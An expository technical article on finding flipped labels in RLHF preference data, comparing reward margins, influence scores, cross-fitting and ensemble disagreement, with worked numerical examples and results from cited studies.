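# Influence scores versus reward margins for finding flipped preference labels

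## Preference pairs, reward margins and flipped labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses to it and marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form a preference pair. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. People are better at comparing responses than at grading them. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a labeler may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still say with confidence which of two responses is more accurate.

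Some preference labels are flipped, meaning that the dataset records the worse response as the chosen one. This can happen when a labeler misreads the question, gets tired, or rewards length and flattery over substance. Training on a flipped label teaches the reward model to prefer the worse response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which a 10% increase in flips cut the trained model's win rate by 30%. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) benchmarks 13 methods of cleaning preference data. The methods that need little extra computation look for flips using signals that training already produces. Influence scores need more computation, because they estimate how each training pair changes the model's loss on a small trusted set of pairs whose labels are assumed to be correct. Whether they find flips that the other signals miss depends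 on the kind of flip and on how one measures success, so both need exact definitions.

### From a comparison to a margin

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe the standard design: a pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, and a linear layer turns the vector into a single number, the reward r. The reward margin m of a pair is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one:

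m = r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected)

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts this difference into a probability that a labeler would choose as the label records:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(m), averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below.

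In an invented example, a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One response says 100 °C and earns a reward of 2.0, and the other says 90 °C and earns 0.5. If the label favors the correct answer, the margin is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the label is flipped and the reward model stays the same, the margin becomes −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The loss rises by exactly 1.5, the size of the original margin, because −log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m for any m. The slope of the loss with respect to m has size 1 − σ(m), which is 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the flipped one. Because the model currently ranks this pair correctly, the flipped label pulls on it about four and a half times as hard as the correct label would.

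All of this assumes that the reward model is fixed. If it trains on the swapped pair, its scores will shift somewhat towards the swapped label, and after enough passes over the data the margin may no longer be negative.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, as Zhao proves. A reward of 2.0 is therefore neither good nor bad on its own. The labels constrain only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so detectors of flipped labels use the margin instead of the raw scores.

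Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves. A margin still exists. DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference copy, and the implicit reward of a response is β log(π / π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models assign to the response and β is a constant. The implicit reward margin is then

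m = β [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ]

and the DPO loss is again −log σ(m). Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, count a pair as an error when this quantity is zero or negative.

The word "margin" has a second use in this literature. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) discusses losses of the form −log σ(m − k) and also calls the term k a margin. This k is a training setting that specifies the minimum amount by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one, whereas the reward margin m is measured on a pair.

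### Flips, close calls and differences of taste

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, one response says Canberra, the other says Sydney, and the labeler marks the Sydney response as better. This label is flipped, because any competent labeler who looked again would reverse it.

Suppose instead that the user wants another word for "quick", and the responses offer "fast" and "rapid". The labeler has to pick one, but it is a close call and neither choice would be much of a mistake.

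Suppose a user asks how to console a grieving friend. One labeler prefers a short, warm reply, and another prefers a list of practical things to do. Each label is right for the person who gave it, so a dataset cleaner that deletes the less common preference removes a point of view without correcting a mistake.

All three can produce a negative margin. A reward model gives each response a single score, so its scores roughly follow the majority's preferences, and the minority's labels get negative margins just as the Sydney label does. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values as factors that affect real labels but that the Bradley-Terry formula does not represent separately.

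Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful labeler still picks the response with the lower true reward 45% of the time when the two rewards differ by 0.2, and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Xu and colleagues separate this ordinary variation from flipping by modeling annotation in two stages. The labeler first forms a preference, which agrees with the recorded label with Bradley-Terry probability p. Then something outside the judgment, such as distraction or tampering, reverses the label with probability ε. The probability of seeing the recorded label is therefore (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is 0.82 when p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

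*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a limit on how well any detector could tell the two stages apart. Suppose someone knows a pair's true margin m exactly and considers a flip as likely as no flip. Their best possible verdict from one annotation is still wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|m|), which is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. Recovering every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of order log n, which is about 9.6 for 15,000 pairs and far larger than the margins of close calls.

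Assuming even odds makes detection look easier than it is, because flips are the minority in real data. If 5% of labels are flips, Bayes' rule gives odds of (0.05 / 0.95) × e^|m| that a label contradicting the true ranking is a flip. These odds exceed one only when |m| is above about 2.9, so even with a perfect reward model, a pair with a margin of −2 is more likely to be unflipped than flipped.

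If flips occur regardless of content, this limit applies to every detector that uses one annotation per pair, including influence scores, and more computation does not remove it. If flips instead depend on an attribute of the responses, that attribute provides evidence beyond the margin. For example, when labelers wrongly favor long responses, the length of the chosen response is evidence about whether the label was flipped, and a method that can use it may detect flips that the margin misses.

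### Planting flips

Nobody has a full list of the wrong labels in a real dataset, so experimenters reverse some of the labels on existing pairs, record which ones, and check how many a detector finds. The results depend heavily on which labels they reverse.

The simplest protocol reverses each label with the same probability, regardless of the pair's content. Im and Li call the result ε-mislabeled data. Luo and colleagues use a version of this protocol on 19,852 comparisons of language-model responses, reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Random flips are as likely to affect easy pairs as hard ones, and a reversed label on an easy pair is easy to spot because the model learns from the rest of the data to rank such pairs the other way. This makes random flipping the easiest test for a margin-based detector. Xu and colleagues argue that it also represents human error poorly, since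 human error depends on what the labeler is looking at.

Systematic flips follow an attribute of the responses. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted flips of this type in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations in which human labelers marked the more helpful reply. They drew 15,000 pairs and labeled the longer response as preferred in 20% of them. The longer response was already preferred in about two thirds of those 3,000 pairs, so only 984 labels, or 6.56% of the full 15,000, were reversed. For sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, they had two language models grade every response from 1 to 5 and averaged the grades. They reversed the label where the chosen response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which altered 4.17% of another 15,000 pairs. Because each set of flips consistently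 favors one attribute, a reward model can learn that attribute as if it were part of what people want.

A third protocol, which Im and Li call ω-uncertain data, makes errors more common as the responses get closer in quality. The better response is labeled as preferred with probability σ(d / ω), where d is the true difference in reward and ω controls how noisy the labels are. At ω = 1 this is the standard Bradley-Terry model, and a difference of 2 gives the wrong label 12% of the time, while a difference of 0.5 gives it 38% of the time. At ω = 4, a difference of 2 also gives the wrong label 38% of the time. These flips are the hardest to detect, for the reason already given, and probably the least worth detecting, because reversing a near-tie does little harm.

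Xu and colleagues let the flip probability depend on a combination of response length, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and so a rough guide to how hard it is to read) and the size of the implicit reward margin, with the weights learned during training. In one of their simulations, Luo and colleagues instead flip labels only on clear-cut pairs, those with an absolute true margin of at least 3.5. A detector's score on one of these designs is little guide to its score on another.

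### Errors that nobody planted

A planted-flip experiment treats every label the experimenters did not flip as correct, even though public datasets already contain some wrong labels. Min and colleagues had people re-examine 100 random pairs from the unaltered Anthropic-HH data, and the reviewers judged 13 mislabeled, 69 correct and 18 tied. Im and Li cite other work that puts the noise in the same dataset above 25%. The two figures may not conflict, since a study that counts some ties as noise will get a higher number. The sample of 100 is also small enough that 13 mislabeled pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 21%.

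If the 13% rate applies to the length experiment, its training set would hold roughly 1,800 labels that were wrong from the start, nearly twice the 984 planted flips. A detector that flags one of these labels is correct, but the scoring counts it as a false alarm. When the planting rule reverses a label that was already wrong, the new label is right, but the scoring also penalizes a detector for leaving it alone.

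This way of scoring may not hurt all detectors equally. A signal that responds to every sort of error will find many of the original mistakes, and each one will lower its measured precision. A method aimed at the planted attribute will find fewer of them and look more precise, even if it finds fewer wrong labels overall.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives every pair a suspicion score, the simplest being the negated margin, and flags pairs that score above a chosen threshold. Three rates describe the results. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of flipped pairs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are flipped, and it is the rate that matters to someone who has to re-read the flagged pairs or plans to reverse their labels automatically.

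Two common metrics summarize a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing then scores the flip rate, which is 0.05 if 5% of labels are flipped. Min and colleagues show AUROC in the body of their paper and average precision in an appendix.

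The two can make the same detector look very different. For example, a detector might have a respectable AUROC of about 0.88 on 10,000 pairs, of which 500 are flipped. If the suspicion scores of flipped and clean pairs form two bell curves of equal width, three possible thresholds give roughly the following results.

| Share of clean pairs flagged | Flips found, of 500 | False alarms, of 9,500 | Precision |
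|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 5% | 260 | 475 | 35% |
| 1% | 130 | 95 | 58% |

At the loosest threshold, the detector finds four in five flips, but five of every six pairs it flags are clean. Reversing all 2,300 flagged labels would fix 400 and break 1,900, leaving the data much worse. Tightening the threshold helps, but even when the detector flags only 1% of clean pairs, its precision is 58% and it misses three quarters of the flips. Its average precision is about 0.4, which is much better than guessing but much lower than a reader would expect from 0.88.

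Precision is low because clean pairs outnumber flips nineteen to one, so a modest error rate among clean pairs produces far more false flags than correct ones. This imbalance does not affect AUROC, which compares one flip with one clean pair regardless of how many there are of each. If half the labels were flips, the same detector would have a precision of 80% at its loosest threshold, with the same AUROC. Luo and colleagues saw the effect of imbalance in their clear-cut simulations, where a rival method caught 99% of flips but also flagged 15% of clean pairs, giving it a precision of 0.35.

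Original errors distort these figures further. If 950 of the supposedly clean labels in the middle row of the table were wrong before the experiment began, and the detector finds them as readily as it finds planted flips, it flags 260 planted flips, 494 original errors and 428 correct labels. Counting only the planted flips as errors gives a precision of 22%, although 64% of the flagged labels are wrong. Precision measured in a planted-flip test is therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting how many flagged labels will prove wrong in practice, and the comparison is fair only to the extent that the detectors find original errors at similar rates.

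### What each method needs

The reward margin takes almost no extra computation, since the training loss already requires it. A loss trajectory, the record of a pair's loss or margin over training, only requires saving numbers that training computes at each pass. Ensemble disagreement, the spread of the margins that several reward models give to one pair, takes little extra computation for a team that trains several models anyway. For other teams it multiplies the computation, and Duan and colleagues consider the computation and memory that ensembles need to be their main drawback.

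Computing influence scores requires a separate loss gradient for each training pair, which gives the direction and amount by which that pair would move each trainable parameter. Min and colleagues trained only a small add-on to an 8-billion-parameter model, but each gradient still had about 42 million numbers. Gradients for 100,000 pairs would take up 15.6 terabytes uncompressed.

Most uses of influence scores also need a trusted set. To find the length flips, Min and colleagues measured influence against 2,629 held-out pairs in which the chosen response was always the shorter one. Building such a set requires deciding in advance that length is the fault to look for, and the reward margin does not use this information. If influence scores outperform the margin, the advantage could come from the gradients, from the extra information, or from both.

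## Low and negative reward margins as a sign of a flip

The simplest way to look for flipped labels is to sort the data by reward margin. A developer trains a reward model on the preference pairs, computes each pair's margin m, and lists the pairs from the lowest margin to the highest. The labels that most strongly contradict the model's scores come first. The developer then chooses a threshold and drops, relabels or down-weights every pair below it.

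Some developers sort pairs by the training loss, −log σ(m), or by the probability that the model gives to the chosen response, σ(m), instead of by the margin m. The order is the same because the probability rises and the loss falls as m rises, so the pair with the lowest margin also has the lowest probability and the highest loss. All three rankings therefore have the same AUROC and average precision, and a detector that ranks pairs by σ(m) under the name "confidence" is also a margin filter. The equivalence fails if the training loss includes a required margin k that varies between pairs, because a pair can then have a high loss just because its k is high.

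Dropping, relabeling and down-weighting fit on a single scale. Luo and colleagues give each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and replace the probability of the recorded label with

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

At w = 1 this is ordinary training. At w = 0.5 the expression equals 0.5 whatever the margin, so the pair has no effect on training, as if it had been dropped. At w = 0 the label is reversed. Relabeling a pair requires more certainty than dropping it, because relabeling a clean pair by mistake adds a new flip to the data, while dropping it loses one good example.

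### Contradictions and close calls

A margin of −3 clearly contradicts the label, while a margin of 0 gives no evidence either way. A filter that removes a fixed share of pairs can easily remove both kinds. If a developer removes the 20% of pairs with the lowest margins and only 8% of all pairs have margins below −1, most of the deleted pairs are close calls or mild disagreements.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to separate these cases during DPO training. Each time a pair comes up, their method takes its implicit reward margin, subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their running standard deviation. The result, z, enters three scores:

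- clean: log a₁ + z / τ₁
- flipped: log a₂ − z / τ₁
- tied: log a₃ − |z| / τ₂

The a terms are fixed starting weights for the three states. The constants τ₁ and τ₂, 0.55 and 1.15 in the default setting, control how quickly the evidence grows as z moves away from zero. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving three weights that add up to one. Training uses these weights to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss for the reversed label, and a loss that pushes the margin towards zero.

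With equal starting weights for the three categories, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation below the average has a 91% probability of being flipped, 6% of being tied and 2% of being clean. For a pair at the average margin, each probability is one third.

Cho and colleagues call the weights "posterior-like" and warn against reading them as calibrated probabilities. One reason for caution is that their method subtracts the average margin. If the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.5 and gets a weight of 70% on the flipped state, even though the model ranks the two responses as the label does. In one of their runs with 5% planted flips, the flipped state had the largest weight for 26% of all pairs, although some of those may be original labeling errors. Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), by Luo and colleagues, also divides by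 a measure of spread but does not subtract the average, so a negative value always means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label.

Subtracting the average changes which pairs cross a threshold but not how the pairs are ranked. With the default constants, the weight on the flipped state rises steadily as z falls, so at any point in training, ranking pairs by this weight is equivalent to ranking them by margin. The detection results for PLC-DPO are therefore evidence about margins in general.

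### How many flips the margin finds

Reward margins identify flipped labels very well when the reward model is nearly right and the flips are obvious. In the simulations of Luo and colleagues, each pair's true margin is a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features, and the fitted model has the same form, so with enough data it could recover the true margins. Their clear-cut design flips 5% or 10% of the labels, all from pairs whose true margin exceeds a minimum size.

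They compared four methods of flagging flips. Trimmed logistic regression, the closest to a plain margin filter, discards the pairs with the highest loss and fits the model to the rest. The mean-shift method gives each pair an extra, penalized term that can absorb a contradiction. For PLC-DPO, Luo and colleagues count a pair as flagged when "flipped" is the state with the most weight. RW-DPO flags a pair by lowering its w below 1. Each cell of the table shows the share of flips found, followed by the share of clean pairs flagged.

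| Method | True margin at least 1.5 | At least 2.5 | At least 3.5 | At least 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed logistic regression | 73% / 1.3% | 86% / 0.8% | 94% / 0.4% | 98% / 0.2% |
| Mean-shift | 96% / 27.9% | 98% / 31.5% | 99% / 34.5% | 100% / 37.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 95% / 18.1% | 98% / 16.6% | 99% / 15.1% | 100% / 13.7% |
| RW-DPO | 70% / 1.2% | 87% / 1.1% | 95% / 0.8% | 98% / 0.5% |
| RW-DPO set to reverse labels, counting only reversals | 27% / 0.0% | 37% / 0.0% | 56% / 0.0% | 85% / 0.1% |

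Plain trimming does about as well as the new method. At a minimum true margin of 3.5, 95% of the labels it flags are flipped, compared with 91% for RW-DPO, 35% for PLC-DPO and 19% for mean-shift.

However, Luo and colleagues tuned every method on a validation set containing 20% of the pairs with their correct labels. The share of pairs to trim therefore came from trusted data, which a developer using a margin filter may not have. A bad choice can do harm, since trimming data with no flips raised the error in the estimated reward weights from 0.16 to 0.72 of their true size. Trimming always removes some pairs. In clean data, those pairs have legitimate labels that went against the majority, so removing them makes the remaining labels look more consistent than people really are.

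For random flips, Luo and colleagues report the error of the fitted model instead of detection rates. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, trimming cut the relative error from 0.63 to 0.41 and RW-DPO cut it to 0.38, while training on the correct labels gave 0.16. Almost all of the gain was in the size of the rewards. Trimming did not improve the direction of the weights, which determines how the model ranks responses. With the symmetric features in this design, random flips shrink the rewards without biasing them towards any feature, so the ranking had little bias to correct.

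Detection is much weaker in real language models. Luo and colleagues reversed some labels at random in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs labeled largely by GPT-4, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO flagged 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% of the clean pairs, for a precision of 40%. Precision was 24% at a flip rate of 10% and 50% at a flip rate of 30%. Random flagging would have a precision equal to the flip rate, so RW-DPO did better than chance at all three rates.

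If suspicion scores are bell-shaped, as assumed before, the result at 20% flips corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. Cho and colleagues measured a similar value, 0.731, for PLC-DPO at the same flip rate. The average weight on the flipped state was 0.47 for planted flips and 0.20 for the other pairs.

Part of the drop from the simulations comes from which labels were flipped. Random flipping also affects close calls, where no detector can identify a flip from one annotation, whereas the clear-cut design flips none of them. The rest of the drop presumably comes from the language model, whose margins are rougher estimates of the true ones.

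Cho and colleagues also scored 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with no planted flips. The weight on the flipped state predicted whether a separate reward model would contradict the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. This measures agreement between two models, which could both be wrong about a label in the same way.

### How training hides a flip

All of these margins come from a model that trains on the same pairs it scores. This in-sample margin requires no extra computation, but each label can influence its own score, and that influence grows as training continues.

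In the first pass over the data, the model learns patterns that many pairs share, for instance that responses with correct facts are better than those with wrong ones. A flip on an easy pair contradicts these patterns and gets a negative margin, say −1.5. Meanwhile, the clean pairs reach large margins and almost stop affecting the model, because the slope of the loss is only 0.05 at a margin of 3. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from flips and pairs of nearly equal responses. A model with millions of adjustable parameters can fit a flip without unlearning the general pattern, by learning something peculiar to that pair, such as a rare phrase in the chosen response. The flip's margin then rises above zero and ends up among those of the clean pairs.

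A simplified calculation shows how quickly the evidence fades. Suppose each pair has one private parameter that adds to its margin, and training raises that parameter at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, 1 / (1 + e^m). If m₀ is the starting margin, the margin after an amount of training t satisfies

m + e^m = m₀ + e^(m₀) + t

| Private fitting, t | Flipped pair | Close call | Clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
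| 0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

A threshold at zero stops working by the second row. The order of the three pairs never changes, so in this calculation a ranking would still work after any amount of memorization. But some real pairs are easier to memorize than others, and once the gap between flipped and clean pairs has shrunk from 3.0 to 0.7, small differences in how easily pairs are memorized can change the order.

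Stopping very early doesn't solve the problem, because a barely trained model has small and uninformative margins. Luo and colleagues found that precision was 17% to 42% after one epoch (one pass over the data), depending on the flip rate, and 24% to 50% after two. Some of this gain may come from a stricter cutoff, since they report using 0.5 units of spread for the one-epoch runs and 0.85 for the two-epoch runs. The margins were still informative after two epochs in their setup, which trained only a small add-on to the model.

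Memorization might also explain a conflict between the two papers. Cho and colleagues obtained their AUROC of 0.731 during a single pass, in which the method scores each pair just before training on it. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the finished model, which had trained on every pair twice. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction, no more than expected by chance. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so memorization is only a possible explanation.

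### Margins from a model that has not seen the pair

Cross-fitting removes the effect of a label on its own score. The developer splits the pairs into, say, five equal parts, trains a reward model on four of them and uses it to score the fifth, then repeats this until every pair has a held-out margin. If a rare phrase appears only in one flipped pair, a model that never trained on that pair cannot have learned to use the phrase to fit the flipped label, so the pair's margin stays negative however many epochs the training runs.

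Five-way cross-fitting takes about four times the computation of one ordinary training run. Splitting the data in half takes only about as much computation as one run, but each model learns from half the pairs, so its margins are noisier. Pairs that share a prompt or a response should stay in the same part, or the model can memorize what they share. The models' margins may also be on different scales, so the developer should standardize them within each part before merging them into one list.

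Neither Luo and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues compared held-out with in-sample margins on planted flips, so the case for cross-fitting rests on the mechanism. The benefit is likely to be small with one epoch of training and large with many.

The third option is to use an existing reward model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with a reward model built on Llama 3. In four of them, the model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contained only coding tasks, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to recognize than a slightly less helpful answer. Similarly, the separate reward model that Cho and colleagues used on UltraFeedback disagreed with 22.9% of the labels.

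Not all of these disagreements are flips. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) had enough annotators to check this in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*. They asked experts to choose between pairs of crystals and compared the choices with a numerical score. About 21% of the votes went against the score, but a model fitted to the choices estimated that only 5% of the labels were reversed.

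To find out whether the other disagreements were random, they had ten experts judge the same 200 pairs. If two experts each depart from the score on 20% of pairs, independently of each other, they should disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. Of the 45 pairings of experts, 44 disagreed less often than independence predicts. The experts departed from the score on the same pairs because they shared a criterion that it left out. If the 5% estimate is right, a filter based on the score would have deleted roughly three genuine judgments for every mistake.

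Djuhera and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering on the reward model's scores alone is not enough, and they combine those scores with ratings of prompt quality. Using an outside reward model also changes the comparison with influence scores, because the model has learned from other people's labels and so works much like a large trusted set. If its training data included the dataset being checked, its margins are not held out either.

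### Flips that look clean

Held-out margins protect against memorizing individual flips, but not against learning a rule from many of them. If a fifth of the labels favor the longer response regardless of quality, each part of a cross-fitting split will contain about the same proportion of such labels, so every reward model will learn to reward length. If the chosen response in a flipped pair is worse by 1 but gets an extra 1.2 for its length, the held-out margin is +0.2 and the filter passes the pair. Splitting the data into more parts does not help. An outside model helps only if it does not share the bias. Cho and colleagues mention a related limitation of their own method, which becomes unreliable when the model in training and its reference copy share systematic errors.

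Luo and colleagues simulated this case by flipping labels more often on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to true quality. When the features were skewed, the flips tilted the learned reward towards the irrelevant feature. The table shows the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, where zero is a perfect match.

| Flip rate | Ordinary training | Trimmed logistic regression | RW-DPO | Correct labels |
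|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 59° | 9° |

At a flip rate of 10%, trimming removes about a quarter of the damage. At 30% it removes almost none, and at 40% the model has learned the bias so thoroughly that trimming makes the damage slightly worse. With symmetric features, the same kind of flipping did not bias the direction of the weights. Systematic flipping therefore does not always make the margin unreliable, but it does when the model can lower its loss by learning the rule behind the flips.

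Flips can also look clean because of which pairs are flipped. Cho and colleagues tested what they call hard-pair flips, a term they do not define, and AUROC fell to 0.29 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.37 at 10%, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. At the lower rates, the method tended to rank planted flips as less suspicious than other pairs. The hard pairs may have been those with low or negative margins before the flip. Reversing a pair with a margin of −1 gives it a margin of about +1, which puts the planted flip among the pairs that look most trustworthy. If so, some of the planted flips would also have corrected labels that were already wrong.

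Such flips may do more harm than their small margins suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic-HH in three ways and compared the resulting reward models with one trained on the unaltered data. The preferred response changed on 20% of test pairs when the reversed pairs were chosen at random, 23% when they had the highest margins, and 40% when they had the lowest. Wu attributes this to close calls supplying a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns from, which fits the steeper slope of the loss near a margin of zero. If the result holds more widely, the flips that a margin filter is worst at finding include some of the most damaging.

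### A threshold that does not stay put

Wu's main experiments concern choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when someone swaps their choice for the alternative. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses, then had to justify their choice. On 200 occasions, the page presented the response they had rejected as their pick. They failed to object 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. A labeler's written justification is therefore weak evidence that the recorded label is right.

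Wu then measured how swapped labels affect reward margins. He trained two models for one epoch on 160,800 Anthropic-HH pairs, swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The average margin halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and at 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks as labeled, barely changed at first. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swapped labels, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and reached chance only at 50%.

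The margins shrink because training on noisy labels makes a reward model's predictions less confident. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the better response is marked as chosen only 1 − ε of the time, even in the most obvious pairs. The best-fitting probability therefore cannot exceed 1 − ε, and no margin can be larger in magnitude than log((1 − ε) / ε). This limit is 2.9 at a flip rate of 5%, 2.2 at 10%, 1.4 at 20% and 0.8 at 30%. With a perfectly calibrated model, a threshold of −2 that worked on data with 5% flips would flag nothing on data with 20%. By the same reasoning, margins should halve by the time the flip rate reaches 25%. DeBERTa fits that prediction, while Gemma's margins shrink more slowly than a calibrated model's would.

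Luo and colleagues point out that margins grow as the model becomes more decisive, and that down-weighting suspicious pairs makes them grow further, so a fixed threshold flags more and more pairs as training goes on. Their method divides each margin by a robust estimate of the spread, 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. In the language-model runs, it flags pairs below −0.85 on that scale. The weight w of a flagged pair cannot fall below 0.54 in those runs, so the most suspicious pairs are nearly ignored but never reversed. Flagging a quota, such as the lowest 10% of pairs, also avoids the problem of scale, but the developer has to guess the flip rate.

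Neither remedy helps if noise also changes the order of the pairs, and Wu's results suggest that it does. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 for DeBERTa trained on the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15 because the rewards had converged towards a single value, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the rewards, was 0.39. Wu describes this as a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, which compares two different coefficients. The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 uses the same coefficient and is more modest, since a correlation of 0.29 means that length accounts for about 8% of the variation in reward.

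Labels swapped half the time contain no information about length, so the remaining tendency to score by length must come from the network. The noisier the labels, the more of the remaining margin reflects tendencies like this. A filter applied to heavily corrupted data will therefore flag too many pairs with a short chosen response and too few with a long one, even when the flips were unrelated to length.

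## Ensemble disagreement and training-loss trajectories

A reward model's margin for a pair depends partly on chance details of training, such as the order in which the model saw the pairs. Retraining on the same data in a different order changes every pair's margin slightly. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging margins across several models, or across several points in one model's training.

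### Mean margin and spread

Suppose M reward models score the same pair and model k gives it the margin m_k. The ensemble mean μ and the spread s are

μ = (m₁ + … + m_M) / M

s = √[ ((m₁ − μ)² + … + (m_M − μ)²) / M ]

The mean works like an ordinary margin with less noise. The spread is the usual measure of ensemble disagreement.

The table covers three invented pairs and five models. The clear flip is the earlier example about Australia's capital, and the close call is the earlier one about another word for "quick". The third pair is about tuning a hurdy-gurdy, which the training data barely cover.

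| Pair | Margins from five models | Mean | Spread | Models that contradict the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear flip | −2.6, −1.5, −2.3, −1.7, −2.4 | −2.1 | 0.42 | 5 |
| Close call | 0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Unusual subject | 2.6, −1.4, 0.3, 2.1, −1.1 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 2 |

Sorting by the mean puts the flipped Canberra pair first, but sorting by the spread puts the hurdy-gurdy pair far ahead of the others, although nothing suggests that its label is wrong. All five models learned from other data that Canberra is the capital, so they agree with each other and contradict the flipped label. Strong evidence against a label in the rest of the data makes a flip clear, and it also tends to make models agree.

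The close call has a small spread because all its margins are near zero, even though the models split three to two over which response is better. Converting each margin m to a probability, σ(m), changes the order. The spread becomes 0.04 for the flip, 0.08 for the close call and 0.31 for the unusual subject. A detector that ranks pairs by disagreement in probabilities or votes will therefore tend to put ambiguous and unfamiliar pairs first and clear flips last.

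The spread is more useful for judging how far to trust the mean. The flip's mean is five spreads below zero and the hurdy-gurdy pair's is 0.3 spreads above it, so a new set of five models could plausibly change the sign of the hurdy-gurdy pair's mean but almost certainly not the flip's. Even when every model agrees on a margin of −0.5, that margin is weak evidence of a flip.

### Errors that the models share

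Each model's margin is the sum of three parts:

m_k = m* + b + e_k

Here m* is the pair's true margin, b is an error all the models share, and e_k is an error specific to model k. If the individual errors are independent and have standard deviation v, their average over M models has standard deviation v / √M, so ten models cut this noise by a factor of about three. The shared error b stays in the mean at full size but cancels out of the spread, because subtracting μ from m_k removes anything the models have in common.

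When flips are systematic, every model learns to reward the attribute they favor, as in cross-fitting, so all the models can give a flipped pair a similar positive margin. The pair then looks clean because the mean is positive and the spread is small, and training more models makes this wrong conclusion look more certain.

Models trained on the same pairs can also all memorize the same random flip. Training each model on its own random sample of the data reduces this problem. If the developer samples with replacement until each sample is as large as the dataset, each pair is missing from about 37% of the samples. In an ensemble of ten, three or four models on average will not have trained on a given pair, so the developer can use their held-out margins for it without extra training runs. Like cross-fitting, resampling does not help with systematic flips.

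### Ten reward models on Anthropic-HH

The best-known ensemble study of preference labels is Wang, Zheng and colleagues' *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They trained ten Llama 2 7B reward models on Anthropic-HH, randomizing the order of the data. About 25% of the training pairs had a mean margin below zero.

When they sorted the pairs by mean margin, the spread was lowest in the middle and higher at both ends. One pair they considered mislabeled had a mean of −5.86 and a spread of 0.75, an ambiguous pair had 0.003 and 0.22, and a clearly correct pair had 9.16 and 0.99. Sorting these data by raw spread would therefore mix the clearest flips with the most trustworthy labels.

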